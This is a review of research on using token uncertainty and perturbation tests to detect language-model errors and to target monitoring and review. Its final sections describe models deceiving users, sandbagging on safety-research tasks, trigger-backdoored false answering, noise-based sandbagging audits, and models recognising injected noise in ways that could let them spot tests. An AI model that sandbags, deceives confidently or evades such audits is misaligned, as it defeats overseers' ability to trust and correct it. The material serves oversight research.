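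When the answer is in a passage, attention heads have to carry it to the position where the model answers. A common error is to carry the wrong item, and masking some heads can expose this error because others may still carry the right one. When the model answers from memory, the fact comes mainly from the weights of its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Attention heads help extract the stored fact whether it is right or wrong, so masking them disturbs the recall of correct and incorrect facts alike.

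A further experiment supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the highest mutual information in each dataset and removed the heads that mattered most to each token. Removing eight heads flipped 42% of these tokens on BabiQA and 63% on TriviaQA, but no more than 1% of the 200 tokens with the lowest mutual information. Differences in margin may explain much of this contrast, since mutual information closely follows entropy. But predictions from memory were at least as fragile as predictions from a text, and their fragility gave no extra information about whether they were wrong.

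Kim and colleagues also asked the SQuAD questions without their passages. They evaluated each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a score that rejects the worst answers first and 0 for random rejection. ASMI's ratio was 0.034 lower than answer probability's with the passages and 0.054 lower without them. Only the second difference was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals for the two differences overlap widely, and nearly all the answers without passages were wrong. The TriviaQA results are better evidence that the source of the answer matters.

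A low ASMI score can also mean that masking hardly affects the model. For Llama-2-7B on BabiQA, the average mutual information was 0.002 nats for both right and wrong answers. ASMI detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.75 for answer probability.

### A second precision or a second order

A test that takes less compute is to give the question to a lower-precision copy of the same model. *One Model, Two Precisions* uses an 8-bit copy to answer multiple-choice questions and a 6-bit copy to check it. The disagreement score is 1 minus the probability the 6-bit copy gives to the 8-bit copy's answer.

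Khan and Kevin T, who wrote the paper, also tried a second pass through the 8-bit copy with each option shifted to the next letter. The score is again 1 minus the probability the model now gives to its original answer. The table shows how well each score detected errors, and how accurate the model was when it answered only the half of the questions that the score rated safest. When they answered every question, the smaller model was right 49.6% of the time and the larger one 67.9%.

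| Score | AUROC, 0.6B model | Accuracy on safest half | AUROC, 1.7B model | Accuracy on safest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.682 | 62.3% | 0.767 | 85.5% |
| Precision disagreement | 0.684 | 63.0% | 0.766 | 85.7% |
| Confidence and precision disagreement | 0.691 | 63.2% | 0.770 | 85.9% |
| Option-order disagreement | 0.732 | 66.2% | 0.809 | 88.4% |

Precision disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.832 with entropy in the smaller model, and adding it to the usual measures of confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.009 over entropy. This gain seems to be real, because it disappeared when Khan and Kevin T shuffled the disagreement scores among questions from the same benchmark with similar entropy.

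The effect does not appear to be specific to rounding. Rounding to 4 bits gave an AUROC of 0.550, while random noise as large as the rounding errors averaged 0.597 over three draws, which ranged from 0.531 to 0.649. A second kind of noise, matched to the errors in each small group of weights, averaged 0.511.

The disturbance also has to leave the model mostly intact. The nearly random 3-bit copy disagreed most with confident answers, so its divergence from the 8-bit copy had an AUROC of 0.410, worse than guessing. Khan and Kevin T also scored four different 4-bit copies by mutual information, the quantity ASMI uses, and these did no better than chance. ASMI removes only a few attention heads from one layer, which disturbs the model less.

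The option-reordering test had a rank correlation of only 0.472 with entropy, and it was better at finding confident errors than either entropy or precision disagreement. In the most confident third of the smaller model's answers, 29.5% were wrong. Within that third, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.755 for option order, 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for precision disagreement.

One question asked for a characteristic of a developed country. The 8-bit copy gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.972 and the 6-bit copy gave it 0.961, so the answer seemed both confident and robust. When the options were reordered, its probability fell to 0.294. The model had apparently chosen partly by position, as had the 6-bit copy. On another question, about water vapour in rising air, the 8-bit copy gave the right answer 0.816 before reordering and 0.764 after. The 6-bit copy gave it only 0.309, so comparing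 the two copies would have raised a false alarm.

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question should not depend on which letter labels each option, so reordering the options tests for a specific fault. Random noise doesn't target a particular fault, which may be why one pass with the options reordered worked better than extra passes through copies of the model damaged by noise.

Which questions are fragile also depends on the version of the model tested. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured how often reordering changed each answer, then added noise the size of 4-bit rounding errors to the weights and measured again. The rank correlation between the two measurements was 0.34 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.50 for one with 1.7 billion. Anyone who plans to deploy a quantized model therefore needs to run the test on that model, not on the original.

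### Finding the wrong step in a solution

The answer to a multiple-choice question can't be worded in different ways, so entropy already measures uncertainty about the answer. In a written solution, some tokens are uncertain only in their wording, and a perturbation may help to exclude them.

In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 responses that contained a wrong step, for each of three models on mathematics and on logic problems. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of every token in the question and response, then measured how much each token's log-probability varied. In a second version, they used gradients to find a small change to the embeddings that made the whole response less likely, and recorded how far each token's log-probability fell.

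When each method could flag 10% of a response, entropy found the first wrong step in 13% to 25% of cases, random noise in 28% to 40%, and the gradient version in 34% to 45%. TokUR, an earlier method that perturbs the weights, found it in 25% to 29%. With 20% flagged, the gap between entropy and the gradient version was smaller. Entropy found the first wrong step in 24% to 50% of cases, and the gradient version found it in 50% to 59%.

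In one logic problem, football players swap positions and Claire should end up as right midfielder. The model wrote that she was "now left midfielder", giving "left" a probability of 0.773 and "right" 0.222. Its final sentence began with "At", which had a probability of 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. Entropy was more than twice as high at "At" as at "left", so ranking tokens by entropy would have put the harmless "At" ahead of the error.

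Under the noise, "left" fell to 0.696 and "right" rose to 0.295, which narrowed the gap between their logits from 1.25 to 0.86. The gap between "At" and "After" changed by no more than about 0.01. The softmax cannot explain this difference, because the logits are computed before it is applied. The layers that produce them were much more sensitive to the noise at the token that decided the answer, which must be the case if sensitivity is to reveal more than entropy does. Wen and colleagues suggest that such tokens carry information from earlier steps, so a disturbance to the earlier text affects them more.

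The model's confidence in "left" was only moderate, though, at 0.773. This case shows that sensitivity can separate a risky choice from a harmless one, but the example is weaker evidence about near-certain predictions.

### How low entropy can hide fragility

A prediction's entropy depends on the total support for each token, not on how many parts of the network supply it. Suppose "bedroom" leads "garden" by 4 logits, so its probability is 0.98 and the prediction's entropy is 0.09 nats. If 16 heads each contribute a quarter of a logit to the lead, removing one leaves a lead of 3.75. If one head contributes 6 logits and the others together favour "garden" by 2, removing that head reverses the prediction. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a test that removes heads.

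Models can also adjust their confidence almost independently of their choice of token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", a small group of units in the last layer with unusually large weights. These neurons write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero (about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small), so they have little direct effect on any logit. But they make the final vector longer, and the model then divides that vector by a measure of its size. This shrinks the part that affects the logits, which narrows every gap between logits.

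To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the effect on the model's predictions, first letting the rescaling change and then holding it constant. Holding it constant removed much of the effect of entropy neurons but made no significant difference for randomly chosen ones. They found entropy neurons in several model families with up to 7 billion parameters. In repeated text, these neurons raised entropy, which limits the penalty when the model is confidently wrong.

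Like a change of temperature, this rescaling changes entropy without changing the risk of a flip, because it shrinks any noise from earlier layers along with the gaps between logits. Stolfo and colleagues did not measure flips under noise, but their mechanism means that two predictions with the same entropy can differ in fragility.

A model can also be confident because it has lost the detail that should have made it unsure. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, changing one of them alters only a thousandth of the head's output. In *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026) gave a model strings to copy, either all 0s or 0s with a single 1. As the strings got longer, average entropy and perplexity became nearly identical for the two kinds, although strings with a 1 are harder to copy. Scores based on attention patterns still distinguished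 them.

Two theoretical results suggest that some losses of this kind are unavoidable. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that transformers with bounded position encodings must either fail to learn some very simple sequences or be uncertain in their predictions, though it notes that writing out intermediate steps might avoid this limit. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a compact decoder-only transformer predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong with very low perplexity. The proof does not show that such sequences are common.

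Errors of this kind are confident but not necessarily fragile. If two inputs produce nearly the same internal state, a little noise will not separate them again, and the wrong prediction may lie on an activation plateau, where it is as stable as a correct one. An attack that pushes an input well past the point where the answer changes may also produce a stable error. A perturbation test can miss such errors, though it can find predictions that depend on too little.

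Reading attention patterns directly may help with some of these cases. Viganò and colleagues built an uncertainty score that defaults to token probabilities but lowers its confidence when attention heads pass on fewer distinct pieces of information. With Llama-3.1-8B, its average prediction rejection ratio on two summarization tasks was 0.507, compared with 0.456 for perplexity. On question answering it scored 0.383, below the 0.421 of the best method that samples several answers. Summaries draw on long inputs, where lost detail should matter most.

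### When an extra pass is worth its cost

If a larger model is available, running it may be a better use of the computing time. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, the 1.7-billion-parameter model could take over questions from the 0.6-billion one, but it read 3.2 times as many weights from memory per question. Overall accuracy rose from 49.5% to 56.7% when the larger model took the 20% of questions with the highest option-order disagreement, and to 53.9% when the 20% were chosen by entropy. But the option-order score needed an extra pass for every question. For the same total number of weights read, 51% of the questions could go to the larger model when chosen by entropy, and accuracy reached 61.3%.

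When no larger model is available, the reordered pass is worth the time because it also improves the answers. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders raised the smaller model's accuracy from 49.5% to 52.3%. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues report no noticeable delay from adding noise injection to a system that already samples several answers.

ASMI's 40 masked passes need about 16 times the computation of one pass over the finished answer. A GPU can process the masks together, so the time for a typical question rose only from 4.1 to 6.4 seconds on CoQA and from 0.75 to 2.5 seconds on SQuAD. Semantic entropy, a standard method that samples ten answers and groups them by meaning, took 8.7 seconds on CoQA and 2.2 seconds on SQuAD.

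ASMI helps with confident answers, so there is little reason to run it on the rest. On BabiQA and CoQA, testing 500 confident answers left nine fewer errors than filtering by entropy, or one fewer error for every 56 tests. Each test takes an extra 2.2 seconds on CoQA, so avoiding one error takes about two minutes of computing. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer could harm a patient, but not for a casual question. The test is also worth running only when the answer has to come from a supplied text, because on TriviaQA the same procedure left more errors than filtering by entropy did.

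## Using uncertainty to decide what to monitor, review and interpret

Checking a model's output takes a reviewer's time or extra computation, so developers can rarely check everything. The value of checking one answer, or one position in a text, is

value = P(error) × harm × P(catch)

Here P(error) is the chance that the output is wrong or that a disturbance will change it, harm is the damage done if that happens, and P(catch) is the chance that the check finds the problem in time. Entropy estimates only P(error). A developer with a fixed number of checks should use them where the product of all three is largest.

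### A budget that entropy would misspend

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and every check catches any error it examines. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Uncertain predictions | Confident predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 800 |
| Chance of error | 10% | 1% |
| Expected errors | 20 | 8 |
| Harm per error | 1 | 20 |
| Value of one check | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total expected harm | 20 | 160 |

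Checking the 200 uncertain predictions finds 20 of the 28 errors, and the split between uncertain and confident predictions detects errors with a respectable AUROC of 0.76. But these checks prevent only 20 of the 180 units of harm. Checking 200 confident predictions instead would prevent 40 units, and checking 200 predictions drawn at random from all 1,000 would prevent 36. Checking a confident prediction is therefore more useful than checking an uncertain one, and the confident group contains eight times as much expected harm.

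In this example, an uncertain prediction is ten times as likely to be wrong, so uncertain predictions would deserve priority if confident errors were less than ten times as harmful. The value of a check also depends on P(catch). Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors in uncertain predictions but only 40% of those in confident ones, perhaps because a fluent, assured passage gives them less reason to look closely. A check is then worth 0.09 units in the uncertain group and 0.08 in the confident one.

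An average harm of 20 may also come from a few very dangerous cases. If 80 of the confident predictions had a harm of 200 and the other 720 had none, checking those 80 would prevent all 160 units of harm. Knowing which outputs set a drug dose or delete a file would then be much more useful than knowing their entropy.

### Review and escalation

Selective prediction sends cases whose uncertainty score passes a chosen threshold to a person or a larger model. Developers usually judge the score by the error rate among the remaining answers. Entropy ranks cases fairly well on some tasks, such as the yes-or-no X-ray questions, but the error rate counts every error equally.

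*ExpSeek* (2026) uses entropy to decide when a web agent, a model that searches and reads pages in several steps, needs help. It fits a logistic curve to the relation between a step's entropy H and the chance that the step is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wH + b)))

The chance reaches 50% at H = −b/w. Resampling the data many times gives a range for this threshold. The agent never gets help when H is below the range, always gets it when H is above, and gets it with some probability in between. Intermediate steps and final answers have separate ranges.

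A 50% cut-off is reasonable if unnecessary help causes about as much loss as help prevents when a step is wrong. More generally, a check is worthwhile when P(wrong) exceeds the loss from running the check divided by (the loss from an error × P(catch)). Suppose w = 2 and b = −2, so that P(wrong) reaches 50% at an entropy of 1 nat. If an error causes 20 times as much loss as a check that always catches it, the cut-off falls to 5%. A step with zero entropy still has a 12% chance of being wrong, so every step is worth checking, whatever its entropy.

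This calculation needs a probability of error, not just a ranking. Post-training, the training that follows initial text prediction, can make these probabilities less accurate. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), for example, showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but much less closely after post-training. A developer therefore has to refit the curve after each round of training, using cases with known answers.

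Training can also make a fixed entropy threshold ineffective. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropies fall as a model becomes more confident, so fewer tokens exceed a threshold set in nats. The paper instead selects a fixed share of each solution's tokens, such as the 10% with the highest entropy. This suits training, where the aim is to treat some tokens differently in every solution. It is less suited to review, because it flags the same share of tokens whether a solution is correct or badly wrong, so the number of flags doesn't indicate risk. It also can't be applied until the solution is finished.

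Higher entropy can be associated with either wrong or correct answers. In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found higher entropy in wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems than in correct ones. In *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images, on 2,000 questions. Its correct solutions had higher average entropy than its wrong ones from beginning to end, so a rule that sent high-entropy solutions to a reviewer would have tended to select correct ones.

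Part of the conflict may come from how the two studies summarise a solution. *Less is More* adds up the entropy of every token in a solution, so longer solutions tend to get higher totals. A 10,000-token solution averaging 0.3 nats per token totals 3,000, while a 5,000-token solution averaging 0.5 totals only 2,500. Reasoning models often write more when they are wrong. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) found far more self-checking steps in Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions than in its correct ones, about 12 times as many on MATH500. The sum may therefore have reflected length more than uncertainty.

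### Where hallucinations begin

A live monitor has to act while the model is still writing, so it matters whether entropy rises when an error begins. Several studies suggest that it does. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) aligned 1,136 hallucinated passages at their first token and found that entropy rose there from 1.18 to 1.66. Writing style may account for some of this signal, though, because the paper also found that the difference in entropy between paired answers to the same questions was 0.295 when different models had written them and only 0.090 when the same model had.

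Deng and colleagues examined 1,228 of Qwen3-VL-8B's solutions. At the first hallucinated token, entropy rose by an average of 0.245 nats from the previous token, compared with 0.012 at a random position in a correct solution. This comparison probably overstates how well entropy signals hallucination, because a hallucination usually begins where the model names an object or states a fact, whereas a random position may be the middle of a word. The first token of a correct claim would be a better control. The difference was much smaller over whole solutions, with entropy jumping sharply at 10.1% of steps in hallucinated solutions and 8.5% in correct ones.

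Hallucinated solutions also had longer unbroken runs of low entropy, averaging 21.4 tokens compared with 17.6. The model seems somewhat overconfident overall, with brief increases in uncertainty as it goes wrong.

*Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70% of errors in models that reason about images came immediately after high-entropy transitions, such as "However" and "Therefore". Errors were about three times as common around these words as in ordinary description. Most transitions could still be harmless. If 2% of descriptive passages contained an error, for example, a threefold increase would leave 94% of transitions without one.

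Knowing when to check also helps little if the check rarely catches errors. In a small sample from the same study, models paused to reconsider without prompting in only 4 of 63 cases. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, the models corrected the error in 8 of 72 cases. P(catch) was about 11%, so even perfectly timed prompts would have left nearly nine in ten errors uncorrected.

A monitor that relies on uncertainty also has little time to detect a hallucination. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied answers in which annotators had marked the hallucinated words. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucination from correct tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the same hallucination, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, which is chance. Once a model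 has written the first part of an invented name, the rest is easy to predict. The typical hallucination was six to eight tokens long, so entropy barely distinguished most of its tokens from correct ones.

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.8 also raises many false alarms when errors are rare. If scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 15% of correct tokens catches the first token of about 56% of hallucinations. In a 1,000-token answer with two hallucinations, the monitor would raise about 150 false alarms and catch one of the hallucinations. No person could review that many alarms, but a program could respond to each one if the response took little compute and did little harm when nothing was wrong.

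### Acting only above a threshold

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the best evidence that entropy can show where to act. It compared base models with "teachers", the same models after reinforcement learning. Whenever a base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, it replaced that model's token with the teacher's preferred token. This affected only 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, yet one 7-billion-parameter model matched its teacher exactly, another came close, and the rest improved substantially.

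The experiment used a better model to supply the right token, but a monitor usually has no such model. The experiment also measured success against the teacher, so confident errors that the base model and its teacher share would not count against the method.

*Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) compares interventions at high-entropy positions with interventions at about the same number of random positions, a control that the steering experiments lacked. At every threshold it tested, the high-entropy interventions reduced performance much more. The paper therefore uses entropy to decide when to refresh the stored information about earlier tokens, which its sparse attention reads only in part. In one example, the model kept rechecking its work under a rival method until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, but it finished in 4,841 with the entropy-triggered method.

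This result is consistent with the *ReQAT* experiment, in which noise did more damage at tokens the model predicted confidently. The expected harm from a disturbance is the chance that it changes the token times the harm of that change. The model predicts most randomly chosen tokens confidently, and a moderate disturbance does not change them, but the noise in *ReQAT* was strong enough to do so. Uncertain positions can therefore be more vulnerable to a moderate disturbance, even if changing a digit does more harm than changing a connecting word.

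The method in *Less is More* tries to improve uncertain tokens without a better model. When entropy exceeds a threshold, the model computes its next-token probabilities a second time after a short added phrase, "OUTPUT ERROR", and then moves away from that second prediction:

new log-probability = 1.5 × normal − 0.5 × after the phrase

If the top token leads another by m logits normally and by m′ after the phrase, the correction changes its lead to 1.5m − 0.5m′, so the other token overtakes it only if m′ is more than three times m. When m is 0.2, m′ must exceed 0.6 for this to happen, and when m is 4.6, m′ must exceed 13.8. The correction would therefore seldom change a confident token under greedy decoding, even if the model applied it everywhere.

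With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the method corrected 21.8% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's tokens and raised its average score from 61.7% to 71.0%. Correcting every token gave a score of 65.2%. About a third of the gain from 61.7% to 71.0% came from one science benchmark where greedy decoding had left the model stuck repeating itself, so some of the benefit came from stopping the repetition. Stronger models gained less, and Qwen3-32B improved by one point at its best setting.

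On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% with no correction and 73.3% with every token corrected. It scored 78.3% when only tokens above 1.5 nats were corrected, and 71.7% when only the others were. Each score comes from eight attempts at 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain over no correction is 11 more correct answers out of 240 and could be due to chance. The direction of the differences fits the idea that interfering with confident steps has little benefit and some risk.

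*Test-time Prompt Intervention* measures how much an entropy trigger contributes to the method's results. When the first token of a new reasoning step has high entropy, the method generates several versions of the step, each starting with a phrase such as "Next" or "Putting it together". It keeps the version that scores best on confidence and a measure of how much the prediction changes between layers. This cut solutions to between 40% and 50% of their original length and raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 74.5% for the unmodified model, 75.8% with the entropy trigger, and 75.4% when the method branched at every step, so the method kept more than half of its accuracy gain without the trigger. Branching at every step also made solutions slightly shorter, at 48.3% of their original length compared with 50.2% with the trigger.

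Deng and colleagues' method, SEED, instead acts only when entropy has just risen by more than 0.25 nats and is still below its average so far. If that average is 0.5 nats, SEED would act on a rise from 0.05 to 0.35 but not on one from 0.6 to 1.5. It then adds a summary of the image to the model's first layer for two steps. SEED improved results on 21 of 27 combinations of model and benchmark and slowed generation by less than 5%.

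SEED therefore uses changes in entropy but deliberately ignores the most uncertain positions. It also caused some errors. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.2-11B gave 646 answers in an invalid format with SEED and 610 without it, while its false "yes" answers barely increased. An automatic response can do harm at every false alarm, so its benefit must also outweigh that harm.

### Choosing positions to interpret

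Researchers who study a model's internals also have limited time, and their interventions change probabilities more at uncertain positions. Suppose changing one component lowers the leading token's advantage by 1 logit. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the leading token's probability falls by 24 percentage points. If they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it falls by 1.7 points. Researchers who can read the logits will measure the same effect in both cases, which avoids the saturation that distorts patching scores. But to find out whether the final answer changes, they have to generate complete continuations. If the answer depends entirely on this token, detecting the effect takes about 30 continuations with the change and 30 without at the uncertain position, compared with about 500 of each at the confident one.

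Uncertain positions also provide natural comparisons. Qian and colleagues examined a case where the model could continue with either "Town", which matched the image, or "Sea", which did not. Because the image and preceding text were the same, they could directly compare the internal states of a true and a false continuation, which began to separate clearly after layer 11. At a near-certain position, the alternative would be a token the model almost never writes.

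Selecting tokens by uncertainty biases the sample. A study of only the most uncertain fifth of tokens would exclude most digits, word endings and copied names, and with them much of the computation that the model performs reliably. An attention head that only copied numbers might appear to have no function in such a study.

Selecting positions by entropy can also create patterns that don't exist across all positions. Suppose two components each push the gap between two tokens up or down by 2 logits, independently and at random. The total is 4, 0 or −4, so the prediction is uncertain only when the components push in opposite directions. A researcher who looked only at uncertain positions would find that they always do, although the components are unrelated.

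Sampling from both groups and weighting the results by each group's share of the text avoids these problems. A researcher with time to examine 100 positions could take 60 from the most uncertain fifth and 40 from the confident remainder. Suppose changing a component alters the final answer at 6 of the 60 and 2 of the 40. The unweighted rate is 8%, but the estimated rate for the whole text is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%, and two-thirds of it comes from confident positions. That estimate is very rough because only two answers changed among the 40, so a researcher who cares about the total would do better to examine more of the confident positions.

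### Deliberate misconduct

So far, "error" has meant an unintentional mistake. A model can also deceive a user or do poor work on purpose. If training has taught it to choose a harmful action reliably, the tokens that carry out the action can be as predictable as those of an honest answer.

Deliberately poor work can also be impossible to detect from a single response. Suppose a model completes 30% of ordinary coding tasks but only 20% of equally difficult ones that the prompt presents as safety research. Each failed task looks like an ordinary failure, so the gap appears only when someone compares many tasks of both kinds. If the tasks are independent, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about 300 tasks of each kind.

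In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) measured token uncertainty during deception in three open models. In one experiment, they told the models to give false answers to ethical dilemmas. Average entropy was 0.16 to 0.23 nats higher than with a neutral prompt in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.04 to 0.08 higher in GLM-4.7-Flash, but 0.06 to 0.14 lower in Qwen3-32B. A monitor that treated higher entropy as a sign of deception would therefore have had the direction wrong for Qwen3-32B.

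Other prompts did not ask for falsehoods, but the scenarios gave the models reasons to mislead. Another language model read each response and its reasoning and judged whether the response was deceptive. The table shows how well low average token probability and low reported belief identified deceptive responses. Reported belief comes from asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct.

| Model and benchmark | AUROC, low token probability | AUROC, low reported belief |
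|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.608 | 0.864 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.716 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, DeceptionBench | 0.754 | 0.600 |

Asking the model worked better than token probability for Qwen and GLM. The GPT-OSS result favours token probability but includes only about 30 deceptive responses. Token probability might do better if it weren't averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning. If five tokens in a 500-token response contain the lie and each has 1 nat of extra entropy, the average rises by only 0.01 nats.

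Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared, such as a female first name. Token probability separated false answers from correct ones in five of six cases, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.98, and often did better than reported belief. In the sixth, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, neither score did better than chance. Token probability there averaged 0.896 for false answers and 0.890 for correct ones. These models may not be deceptive in the ordinary sense, since they usually reasoned as if the false answer were true. But the Qwen result shows that a model can be trained to give false answers as confidently as correct ones.

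Confidence can also make deception harder for people to catch. Asad and colleagues asked models how firmly they could defend their answers, which they call commitment. When people compared two deceptive responses to the same prompt, they said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. Commitment is not the same as low entropy, but if confident lies also persuade reviewers, P(catch) is lowest for some of the most harmful responses.

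Entropy is therefore a poor guide to where to check for deliberate misconduct. The stakes of an action are a better guide, and some checks should be random so that a model cannot escape review by being confident. If a model misbehaves 50 times, and reviewers read a random 5% of its actions and recognise half of the bad ones they read, they have a 72% chance of catching it at least once.

### Noise as an audit for hidden ability

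A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly on a test. Its wrong answers may be fragile even when it gives them confidently. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an audit based on this possibility, in which Tice and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a model's weights and repeated the test. Noise usually worsens the performance of a model that isn't sandbagging, but it sometimes improves that of one that is, apparently because it disrupts the mechanism that lowers performance before it destroys the underlying ability.

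Suppose a model's knowledge adds 4 logits to the right answer and a sandbagging mechanism adds 8 to a wrong one. The wrong answer leads by 4 logits and has a probability of 98%. If noise removes 60% of the mechanism's effect but only 10% of the knowledge's, the right answer leads by 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4 logits and its probability rises from 2% to 60%. Entropy on the normal run would not have revealed the problem, because it is low when the model is this confident. If the noise weakened both effects equally, the model would stay wrong and the audit would miss the sandbagging.

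Tice and colleagues summarise the result as an improvement ratio, the highest accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. Taking the highest value favours lucky runs. If an honest model scores 50% and noise only makes each run vary by about 5 points, the best of ten runs will average nearly 58%, giving a ratio of about 1.15. Auditors therefore need to know what ratios honest models produce on the same test.

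*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tried a variant of the method on models that another team had trained to sandbag. Adding noise sometimes raised the models' scores, but it also raised their scores, often by slightly less, after a password had unlocked their full ability. The paper concludes that the method is unreliable and cannot distinguish sandbagging from a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability. The method also needs many runs, which take a lot of compute when each task takes an agent a long time.

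The audit also requires the ability to change the model's weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out. Outside testers who see only a model's answers have to look for other signs of sandbagging, and low accuracy is a weak one. In earlier auditing games, sandbagging models defeated accuracy-based tests by imitating weaker models.

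Another concern is that a model might detect the noise. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They gave four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters two sentences, disturbed the activations for one sentence and asked which it was. With enough noise, every model answered correctly about 80% of the time or more, and two Qwen3 models reached 100%.

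The noise might have made the models choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To test this, the researchers disturbed one sentence in the same way but asked about content, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of noise levels at which it located the noise better than chance and still answered at least 95% of the content questions correctly. This range was extremely narrow for Llama-3.1-8B, so its result is less convincing than those of the Qwen models.

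Noise is easier to recognise in one of two sentences than in an audit, where noise in the weights affects the whole text, leaving no clean sentence for comparison, and the auditor does not ask about it. The experiment also did not test whether models behave differently when they detect a disturbance. If they do, a sandbagging model could treat noise as a sign of a test and continue to underperform. Fornasiere and colleagues raise a similar concern about dropout, which sets random activations to zero. Some developers use dropout only in training, so a model that recognised it could tell training from use, although the researchers expect that developers could remove this signal fairly easily.
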